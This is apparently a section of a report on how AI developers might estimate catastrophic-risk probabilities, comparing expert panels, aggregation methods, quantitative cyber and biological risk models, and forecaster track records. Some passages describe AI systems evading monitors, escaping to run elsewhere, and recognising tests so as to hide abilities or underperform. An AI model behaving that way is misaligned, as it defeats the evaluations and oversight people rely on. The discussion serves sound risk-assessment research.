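The participants then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups' estimates. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to generate 75 more such questions, and asked how informative each answer would be about the risk of extinction. A developer could turn the most informative questions into triggers that people with very different estimates would accept. But if the groups keep interpreting the same evidence so differently, a panel's estimate will depend heavily on how many members come from each group.

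### Wording

The answer format can also change estimates. With a "1-in-X" format, the public's median estimate was 1 in 30 million instead of 2 percent for extinction from AI, and 1 in 15 million instead of 5 percent for extinction from any cause. The institute changed the example probabilities along with the format, so it is unclear which had the larger effect.

AI's share of the total hardly changed between formats, at 40 percent of the median in one and 50 percent in the other. People seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers but almost no idea of the absolute probability, which a trigger like the running rule needs.

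Experts are probably less prone to such effects, but not immune. The organizers of the 2022 tournament gave participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk that began with 5 percent, which may have drawn their answers toward that figure. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. A separate group, asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent, though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

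The institute misreported its expert panel's answers to one question. It had asked what share of the panelists would say in 2030 that a particular scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute's report presented as the probability of the scenario until readers objected. The two are different because a forecaster who is sure that 23 percent of panelists will choose the scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that all of them will and a 77 percent chance that none will.

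### Combining the estimates

Even if every panel member answers the same well-worded question, someone has to combine the answers into one number. If four members answer 0.5, 2, 10 and 90 percent, the mean is about 26 percent, but the median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 6 percent.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The four odds are about 0.005, 0.020, 0.111 and 9. Their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is about 0.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10/1.10, or about 9 percent. With a limit of 10 percent, the trigger would fire only if the panel used the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

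Extreme answers also affect the three methods differently. Scribner cites the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts his p(doom) at 99.99 percent. The table shows how each method's result changes if the most worried panel member adopts that figure, or if the least worried member says one in a million.

| Method | Original answers | 90% becomes 99.99% | 0.5% becomes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
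| Mean | 26% | 28% | 26% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9% | 37% | 1% |

The mean suits a developer who thinks one of the four members is right but has no idea which. It also fits the earlier cost-benefit formula, which multiplies the probability by the loss. But in this example, one member's estimate accounts for nearly 90% of the mean.

The geometric mean of odds responds better to new evidence. If a new result leads every member to triple their odds, the pooled odds also triple, raising the estimate from 9 to 23 percent. The arithmetic mean rises only from 26 to 32 percent, because the most worried member's probability was already high and could not increase much. However, the table shows that one extremely confident member can move the geometric mean to almost any value. It also fails if anyone answers 0 or 100 percent, as some AI researchers did in 2023.

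The running rule uses the median, so no single panel member can move the result far by exaggerating, as long as the middle answers are close together. AIRO also uses a plain median. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, which would suit a panel whose members update at different times.

The median works badly when a panel splits into two camps. A nine-member panel with the views of the institute's two opposing groups might have five members at 0.12 percent and four at 20 percent. Its median would be 0.12 percent. If a concerned expert replaced one skeptic, the median would jump to 20 percent, while the mean would rise only from 9 to 11 percent.

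If the panel's members broadly agree, it makes little difference whether a developer uses the mean or the median of their estimates. AIRO's median for 2050 is 6 percent and its mean is about 5 percent. But in the 2023 survey the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, so a trigger set at 10 percent would have fired on the mean but not on the median. A developer should therefore decide how to choose the panel and combine its answers before the first estimates come in, while nobody knows which choice would make the trigger fire.

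## Estimates built from models of how harm occurs

Risk modelers estimate the probability of each step toward a harm and combine the results, replacing guesses with measurements when they have them. They therefore have to specify how the harm would happen, which a panel member who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent doesn't have to do. Nuclear engineers have built risk models this way for decades, and researchers are now adapting them to AI.

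### From a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide risk modeling into six steps: choose scenarios, break each into parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose measurements of what AI can do, estimate how AI changes each part, and combine the results.

A scenario consists of an attacker, a target and a method. Standard lists of these give 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone, so Murray and colleagues keep a small set of plausible scenarios, mostly of kinds that are already common or that AI would do most to help. The expected harm per year in each scenario is

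attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Suppose that 20 criminal groups each try to extort large companies five times a year, that 2 percent of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 30, the attempts per group to ten and the success rate to 3 percent. The expected harm rises by $350 million to $450 million a year, which is 4.5 times the original figure even though no single input more than doubled.

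The probability of success usually has to be broken down further. If an attacker must complete every step, the modeler multiplies the probabilities of the steps. When any one of several routes is enough, the modeler subtracts the probability that they all fail from one. For example, if an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting into a network by phishing and a 20 percent chance of getting in through a software flaw, the probability of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 percent. If the attacker then has a 50 percent chance of installing the malware, the whole attack succeeds 22 percent of the time.

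Figures for the world without AI come mainly from incident records and case studies, and specialists review the figures. To test whether these reviews catch errors, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and a field with plenty of data.

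Estimating the effect of AI is harder. Murray and colleagues choose a benchmark relevant to a step, pick about five of its tasks in order of difficulty, and ask experts, for example, how likely a crime group with full access to an AI model is to develop this type of malware if a given task is the hardest coding task the model can solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, recruited nine experts for a single scenario and used AI models to simulate experts for the others, with one human checking for implausible values. In earlier tests, the simulated experts agreed closely with only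 one of two groups of human experts.

To measure how uncertainty in the inputs affects the estimate, a computer draws a value for each input from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation). In the extortion example, suppose each of the four inputs could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is uncertain by a factor of about nine either way, from $11 million to $900 million. If one mistaken belief about AI pushes all four inputs in the same direction, the factor is 81. Murray and colleagues partly address this by drawing all the inputs in each run from the same expert, so that an optimist's answers stay together.

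The method still tends to underestimate risk. It assumes that attackers have only the routes in the model, and the experts' ranges describe average outcomes, which leaves out much of the danger from rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues advise modeling those losses separately. They also found that scenarios had to be very detailed before anyone could estimate them credibly, so their models cover only part of the possible harm and don't give a total risk that a developer could compare with a limit.

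### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying average success rates can give a badly wrong estimate when the same factor affects several steps. Suppose an attack has six steps and attackers succeed at each one half of the time. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. But suppose half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90 percent of the time, while the other half succeed 10 percent of the time. The average for each step is still 50 percent, yet the whole attack succeeds 27 percent of the time, because a skilled attacker who completes the first step will probably complete the others too.

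A Bayesian network can represent this as a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as the attacker's skill, and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks because they can combine test results, incident data and expert opinion and update every probability when new evidence arrives. Murray and colleagues use a simplified network to combine their estimates.

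One way to update an expert's estimate with new data is to treat the estimate as a number of imaginary observations. If an expert thinks attackers succeed 10 percent of the time, and the modeler gives that opinion the weight of 20 attempts, it counts as 2 successes in 20. If attackers then succeed in 4 of 10 real attempts, the combined estimate is 6 in 30, or 20 percent. A trigger could use an estimate updated this way, as long as someone keeps supplying data.

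Checking whether a whole network is right is difficult because there is no record of intolerable AI disasters to compare it with. Jackson and colleagues suggest, among other tests, giving a network only the data available before a known incident and checking whether it predicts the incident. One such incident is a 2025 campaign in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. Passing the test on this incident would show that a network can predict extortion, but it would be weak evidence that the network can predict far larger harms.

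### Cybercrime worked through

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of how harm occurs to compare AI companies' safety thresholds. OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what an AI model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the extra harm it might cause, so the paper converts both into expected harm per year.

For each of ten kinds of attack, the calculation multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, with and without AI, and takes the difference. It assumes that AI brings additional attempts while existing attackers carry on as before, so the difference is the harm from the additional attempts. For phishing, it assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10 percent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. It assumes AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12 percent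 succeed, for an additional $19.2 billion.

| Kind of attack | Harm without AI | Additional attempts | Success rate of additional attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80bn | 20% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| Common malware | $40bn | 15% | 12% | $7.2bn |
| Business email fraud | $85bn | 15% | 20% | $15.0bn |
| Ransomware against small firms | $55bn | 10% | 30% | $8.25bn |
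| Ransomware against large firms | $100bn | 10% | 60% | $12.0bn |
| Data theft from large firms | $50bn | 10% | 60% | $6.0bn |
| Four more sophisticated kinds | $90bn | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $0.25bn |
| Total | $500bn | | | $67.9bn |

The result applies to an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, if any customer could use it online.

Only two of the inputs come from outside evidence. One is the $500 billion total, which is Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate dates from 2026, so it presumably already includes some crime committed with AI. The other is the 60 percent success rate, which comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. In that test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step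 attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues assumed everything else, including how the $500 billion divides among ten kinds of attack, which they adjusted until the parts summed to the total. They say this openly and describe the figures as illustrations of the method.

The test result is the only measurement of AI used in the total, and it has little effect. If Mythos Preview had failed all ten attempts, the total would still be $49.9 billion, because most of the added harm comes from the assumed growth in phishing and other common crime. A trigger based on this total would therefore barely respond to the test result.

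The assumptions affect the estimate much more. If existing attackers also used the AI model and succeeded at the higher rates, the added harm would be about $164 billion. If defenders used AI to prevent three quarters of the added harm from the first four kinds of attack, about $31 billion would remain.

Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance of a successful intrusion by multiplying its seven uncertain steps, using figures for a similar attack from Barrett and colleagues:

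0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

This is a seventh of the 60 percent from the simulated network. Some of the gap may arise because a simulation differs from a real company and the borrowed figures are for ransomware. But both numbers are supposed to estimate the same thing, and Anterola and colleagues don't resolve the disagreement.

They put much weight on only one conclusion, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion, which lowers the added harm to $13.6 billion. However, that check does not vary the assumed growth in attacks. If AI increased the number of phishing attempts by 0.2 percent instead of 20 percent, and other kinds of attack by proportionally less, the total would fall below $1 billion.

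The calculation also doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. California's billion-dollar threshold applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is mostly the sum of millions of small frauds. Only two of the ten kinds of attack do more than $1 billion of damage on average, and by the authors' figures AI would add about one successful attack of those kinds every 400 years. That estimate uses the model's least certain inputs. The running rule, which concerns a million deaths, would need a model that estimates how large a single event could become and how many people it would kill.

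### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula, with harm measured in casualties, but decline to put numbers into it. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times, so nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they would succeed or how many people would die. No later data could correct guesses about these values, whereas researchers can correct estimates for cybercrime against breach reports because cyberattacks are constant.

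Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. Frontier models score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology, compared with about 22 percent for human experts, but the test covers only one stage of a long process. A controlled study by the research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with the AI models of the time and plans made without them. The study rated whole plans, so it gives no probabilities for individual stages. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores on written protocols to 1.82 times the level without it, and Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times, but the successor to Opus 4.5 was judged slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and Anthropic reported no margins of error. No single existing test covers the whole process, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has been validated by several groups.

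Anterola and colleagues argue that AI help with information may not raise the danger much while the physical work remains difficult. Their formula only partly supports this, because if AI raises a novice's chance of completing the planning stage from 5 to 100 percent, a successful attack becomes twenty times as likely, however hard the other stages are. The absolute probability may still be tiny, but a twentyfold increase matters for an attack that could kill millions. They also note that some stages can be completed by several routes. If three independent routes each work 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent, so a model that includes only one route understates the risk.

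Experts can still forecast an epidemic directly, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did. Anterola and colleagues object that an estimate built from stages would have no firmer basis than such a forecast until someone elicits and compares probabilities for each stage.

### Automated AI research

Anterola and colleagues don't estimate expected harm for AI that automates AI research. Such AI has no precedent and no single route to harm, and it could make almost every other danger worse. They instead propose a limit on the speed of progress, which a company crosses if AI speeds up progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

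They chose this limit because it fits the largest developers' frameworks. Anthropic's framework refers to twice the normal progress over a year, which is 12 extra months of progress. Five times the normal speed for three months also adds 12 months.

Anthropic's best score on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, which is under the fivefold limit. This limit is much easier to check than a probability of disaster. But the index can't show whether AI caused the acceleration, and the limit detects a speedup only after it has happened. The limit also doesn't measure how dangerous a fivefold speedup would be.

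### Whether loss of control fits the method

Murray and colleagues think their method should also work for loss of control, since that too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. A model might include the probabilities that an AI system develops a harmful aim, that it gets past its monitors, that it obtains enough money and computing power to keep running elsewhere, and that people then fail to stop it. The reader of AI as Normal Technology who multiplied five guesses built a small model of this kind.

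The early steps are the most promising to estimate, because developers can count how often their agents evade restrictions, and incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July provide some evidence from outside planned tests. There is no comparable evidence for the last steps. There is also no baseline, because the risk is zero without AI.

A more basic difficulty is that these models assume the ways a system can fail are known in advance. Engineers usually know this about a machine, but Jackson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the assumption fits general-purpose AI poorly, because such AI operates in open-ended settings and can conceal its own errors. A list of routes to a takeover will probably omit some, and a capable system might look for the ones omitted.

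Copies of an AI system are also unlikely to fail independently. Suppose a developer runs a million agents, each with a one-in-a-million chance of turning against it. If the agents fail independently, about one should turn. If they all share the same flaw, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them turn at once. The average number of rogue agents is one in both cases, so a model that reports averages gives the same result for both, even though only all the agents turning at once is likely to be a catastrophe.

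A risk model of loss of control would add little to a panel's direct estimate, because its overall probability would depend so heavily on judgments about the final steps. The model could still help a developer decide which step to study or defend first.

### AI models that suspect a test

Every risk model that relies on tests assumes that AI systems behave in tests roughly as they do elsewhere. This assumption is becoming harder to defend because developers' recent reports note that their models increasingly recognize evaluations. Anterola and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Opus 4.5's successor seemed less helpful in Anthropic's trials, since a model that recognizes a trial may underperform in it. Monitoring AI systems in use may not make up for weaker tests, because several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening too, according to AISI's *How AI systems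 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

An AI system might behave better than usual or hide what it can do when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a system behaves well in all of 1,000 test cases but suspects a test in 960 of them. If every case is informative, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the system misbehaves less than about 0.3 percent of the time. If only the other 40 are informative, the tester can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 7 percent.

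The true loss of information is probably smaller, because a system can consider that it is being tested and still behave as it normally would. It could also be larger, since a system may suspect a test without mentioning it. Testers can compare behavior with and without stated suspicion, but if a system suspects a test nearly every time, they have few cases without suspicion to use in the comparison.

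For a risk model, the worst feature of this problem is that it affects many inputs at once. Suppose tests put the chance that an AI system can complete each of two steps at 5 percent, which gives 0.25 percent for both. Now allow a 20 percent chance that the system hid its abilities in both tests and that the true figure for each step is 50 percent. The combined estimate becomes

0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.2%,

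about 20 times the original. Murray and colleagues expect that if modelers included the chance that tests fail to bring out a system's full abilities, it would outweigh every other input. Their published method assumes that the test results are accurate.

### The chance that the model is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe a limit on every calculation of a rare disaster's probability. The result is the probability of the disaster given that the argument is sound. The argument may be unsound because the theory behind it is false, the model leaves something out, or someone has made an arithmetical mistake.

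Let *p* be the probability the model gives, *e* the chance that the model is wrong, and *s* the probability of the disaster if it is. The full probability is

(1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × *s*.

Suppose a model puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong and, if it is, a 1 percent chance of the disaster. The possibility of error adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the risk and accounts for almost all of the total, which is about 10,000 times the model's estimate. Refining the model until its estimate fell to one in a trillion would leave the total practically unchanged.

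Ord and colleagues use the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing fears of this kind spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It argues that such a number isn't robust, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is so much greater than the probability it gives.

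How much this matters for AI depends on where a developer sets the limit. Suppose a risk model has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and that catastrophe has a 10 percent probability if it is wrong. The possibility of error then adds half a percentage point to the estimate. With a limit of 20 percent, as in the running rule, half a point rarely changes the decision. With a limit of 0.1 percent, which the cost-benefit formula gave for a $100 trillion loss, half a point alone exceeds the limit, even if the model's estimate is zero. A risk model could not turn off such a trigger unless people trusted it far more than anyone has reason to trust a model of AI today.

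Model error can also make the danger look greater than it is. Suppose a model gives an estimate of 25 percent but has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and the true risk is 2 percent if it is wrong. The full estimate is then about 18 percent, and the running rule's trigger shouldn't fire.

Researchers can reduce *e* by independently building a second model and investigating disagreements between the two, such as the sevenfold gap in the cyber case. But a developer who switches from the panel to a risk model will still need the panel to estimate *s*.

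## How accurate the estimates are, and how accurate a trigger needs them to be

Risk models and panels both depend on judgments about events that have never happened. Researchers can test the panels' forecasters on other questions whose answers become known. They can also calculate how accurate an estimate must be for a trigger based on it to do more good than harm.

### Calibration and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as she says they will. For example, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10 percent chance should occur. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

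The Brier score measures both qualities. It is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The score is "proper", so forecasters get the best result on average by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is also proper but penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. It gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to an event that then happens.

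The Brier score hardly distinguishes between forecasters of rare events. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1 percent scores 0.000001. Both are very close to a perfect score of 0, even though the first forecast is ten times the second.

### Years without a catastrophe

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year and another at 1 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe are 99 percent likely if the first is right and 90 percent likely if the second is. After those ten years, someone who initially thought both equally likely to be right should favor the first by 52 to 48. It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe to make the odds ten to one.

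A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the higher estimate, but it would come too late for the trigger. People might also draw the wrong lesson from it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on disasters that happened rewards those who always predict disaster. In the paper's simulation, one forecaster makes the best possible predictions and another adds a large constant to each of those predictions. The second forecaster's average error is about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64), but on the most extreme 5 percent of outcomes the second does better (1.16 against 1.35).

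Estimates can be checked for consistency without knowing the outcome. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, give the example of someone who sees a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. People who add the yearly risks get 100 percent, and people who average them get 1 percent. A developer could reject panel members whose estimates for one, three and ten years are inconsistent, though consistent estimates can still be wrong. Researchers have also designed payments meant to reward honest answers when nobody will learn the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) finds that experiments often fail to show convincingly that these payments work, partly because many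 participants did barely better than guessing.

### Forecasts that have come due

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risk had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, which supports using a panel, but the median did not clearly beat the trend formula.

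The forecasters did worse on AI. The institute looked at four results, including scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, experts had given these outcomes a probability of 24.6 percent and superforecasters 9.7 percent. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 percent.

The same thing has happened since. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Todd, whose own forecast was higher than most, expected AI to score 32 percent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median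 AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about timing. According to Todd, events they expected within six months took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario from the AI Futures Project, was also among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed it described.

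These comparisons are less decisive than the number of misses suggests. Todd chose the questions and is partly judging his own work. The misses also have a common cause, which is that many people expected progress to slow down again after it sped up in 2024. That mistake alone would have made a forecaster miss on most of the tests, so the record is closer to one large error than to a dozen separate ones.

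AI models have become good forecasters. ForecastBench tests people and models on events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. When the test launched, *ForecastBench* (2024) reported that superforecasters beat the best models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 the difference between superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also came close to superforecasters.

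The human side of this comparison is weak. The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally work together and update. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or machine, had demonstrably beaten those prices. This matters for a trigger because a system that forecasts well by following markets would have no reliable market price to follow for the end of civilization.

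Metaculus uses fresh human forecasts, which makes its comparison fairer. In spring 2026, it compared the median forecast of ten professional forecasters with that of the ten best bots on 99 questions, nearly all of which resolved within a few months. The bots trailed by 1.25 points per question, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier they had trailed by 20 points. By summer the gap was 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. AI models are therefore about as good as skilled people at forecasting the next few months, and a developer can consult them every week at little cost.

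### Rare and distant events

The longest test of expert forecasts began in 1988, when Philip Tetlock asked people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He repeated the exercise in 1997 and added questions about national borders. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after the last forecasts came due in 2022. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, where lower is better, compared with 0.057 for other participants. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other participants (0.097 against 0.092). *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to critics of the study, reports that in 25-year forecasts, proliferation specialists rated a country that became a declared nuclear power as riskier than one that didn't about 97 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for generalists.

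These results show that a long time horizon alone doesn't make forecasting hopeless. But the study included only 47 forecasters, and just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed their nuclear status. The events were also much more common than catastrophes, since 12 percent of the 25-year proliferation questions resolved yes. Participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round any probability below 5 percent to zero, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a 1 percent risk from a 4 percent one.

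Other research suggests that skilled forecasters can make such distinctions when rare events have precedents. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that using precise numbers instead of words or coarse scales improved accuracy most for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. However, *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) cites earlier studies showing that people in general tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. If panels estimating the probability of AI catastrophe share this tendency, their estimates are too high.

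In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. The most accurate forecasters did not consistently favor either high or low estimates, so a developer could not have settled on an estimate of the long-term risk by adopting their view. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will allow the same comparison for accuracy over about eight years.

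The running rule also requires a conditional forecast, the probability of catastrophe if the safety share stays at 6 percent. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier, the models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast may understate the risk of holding the share at 6 percent regardless of how safe AI looks, because developers would be more likely to leave it there if AI looked safe. The panel has to estimate the effect of holding the share there, which nobody can observe directly. One proposal is to practice on a computer strategy game, where researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and replay it many times. This would measure whether a forecaster can separate causes from coincidences in the game, but not outside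 it.

### Whether faster progress means more risk

If forecasters expected slower progress than there has been, they may also have underestimated the danger. The expert panel's answers allow a rough correction. The panel's median estimate of a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08 percent if AI progressed slowly and 1 percent if it progressed rapidly. Suppose a forecaster considers only these two scenarios and gives the rapid one a 10 percent chance. Her overall estimate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.08%, or 0.17 percent. If recent progress persuades her to raise that chance to 50 percent, her estimate rises to 0.54 percent, about three times as high.

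This correction is worth making, but it is small compared with the hundredfold gap between the most concerned and the most skeptical forecasters, who mainly disagree about what advanced AI would do. It may also be too large. Capabilities have progressed faster than expected, but Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Catastrophe may depend more directly on capability, since a single escaped system could do harm before companies adopt it. People who predicted rapid progress deserve more trust on how soon dangerous AI will exist, but their record doesn't show that they are right about whether people will keep it under control.

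### False alarms and misses

Suppose a developer sets its limit at 2 percent, and the panel's estimates are not systematically above or below the true risk, meaning the probability an ideal forecaster would give with today's evidence. Assume also that the errors in the log odds are normally distributed, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of ten in the odds. About two thirds of estimates then fall between a tenth of the true odds and ten times the true odds. Nobody can measure the real scatter without knowing the true risk, but a factor of ten is plausible, since the median expert and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of eight.

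If the true risk is 1 percent, the odds are 1 to 99. The odds at the 2 percent limit are 1 to 49, which is 2.02 times as high. The base-10 logarithm of 2.02 is 0.305, so the trigger fires if the estimate is more than 0.305 standard deviations too high, which happens 38 percent of the time. If the true risk is 10 percent, the odds are 5.44 times those at the limit. The trigger then fails to fire if the estimate is more than 0.736 standard deviations too low, which happens 23 percent of the time.

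| Standard deviation of the error in the odds | False alarm (true risk 1%) | Miss (true risk 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 38% | 23% |
| Factor of 3 | 26% | 6% |
| Factor of 2 | 16% | 1% |

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on what the errors cost. For a shift that costs $10 billion and cuts the risk of a $5 trillion loss by a tenth, the earlier cost-benefit formula gives a limit of 2 percent. At a true risk of 1 percent, the shift prevents $5 billion of expected loss, so a false alarm wastes a net $5 billion. At a true risk of 10 percent, it prevents $50 billion, so a miss gives up a net $40 billion. The next table gives the average cost of errors under four policies. In the middle column, the developer initially thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 or 10 percent. In the last column, it thinks 1 percent is nine times as likely as 10 percent.

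| Policy | Equally likely | 1% nine times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Never shift | $20bn | $4.0bn |
| Always shift | $2.5bn | $4.5bn |
| Trigger, errors of a factor of 10 | $5.6bn | $2.6bn |
| Trigger, errors of a factor of 3 | $1.9bn | $1.4bn |

If the panel's estimates have errors of a factor of ten, a developer who considers both risks equally likely would do better to ignore the panel and shift its research at once. It could lower the limit to avoid misses, but the best limit is about 0.03 percent, and at that limit the trigger fires 93 percent of the time even if the true risk is only 1 percent. The same panel is useful to a developer who thinks the lower risk is much more likely, because that developer would otherwise find it hard to choose between always shifting and never shifting. So a trigger doesn't need a very accurate estimate when the decision would be close without one, but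 only a much better estimate would justify changing a decision that isn't close.

Checking the estimate every quarter increases the number of false alarms. If the true risk is 1 percent and the panel's errors are independent each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 85 percent. In practice, most of the error would probably carry over from one quarter to the next, because the same people would be making the same assumptions. This would reduce false alarms, but a panel that misses the danger in January would probably still miss it in October.

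A larger panel reduces only the errors that its members don't share. If ten forecasters' errors are independent, combining their forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds reduces a typical error of a factor of ten to a factor of about two. If half the variance comes from an error they all share, no number of forecasters can reduce the typical error below a factor of about five. Adding weak forecasters can make the combined forecast less accurate. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots finished almost level with them.

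### Acting on changes in the estimate

A developer could avoid persistent errors by acting when the estimate rises, whatever its level. Suppose the errors again have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, but 90 percent of the variance is a fixed error and only 10 percent is new each year. The error in the year-to-year change then has a standard deviation of a factor of 2.8. If the developer shifts its research when the estimated odds triple within a year, it has a 14 percent chance of a false alarm in a year when the risk doesn't change. If the true risk rises from 1 to 10 percent within a year, the developer has a 10 percent chance of missing the rise. Both figures are less than half those for the trigger based on the level. But if only half of the variance is fixed, the figures are 32 and 29 percent, and the change is hardly a better guide than the level.

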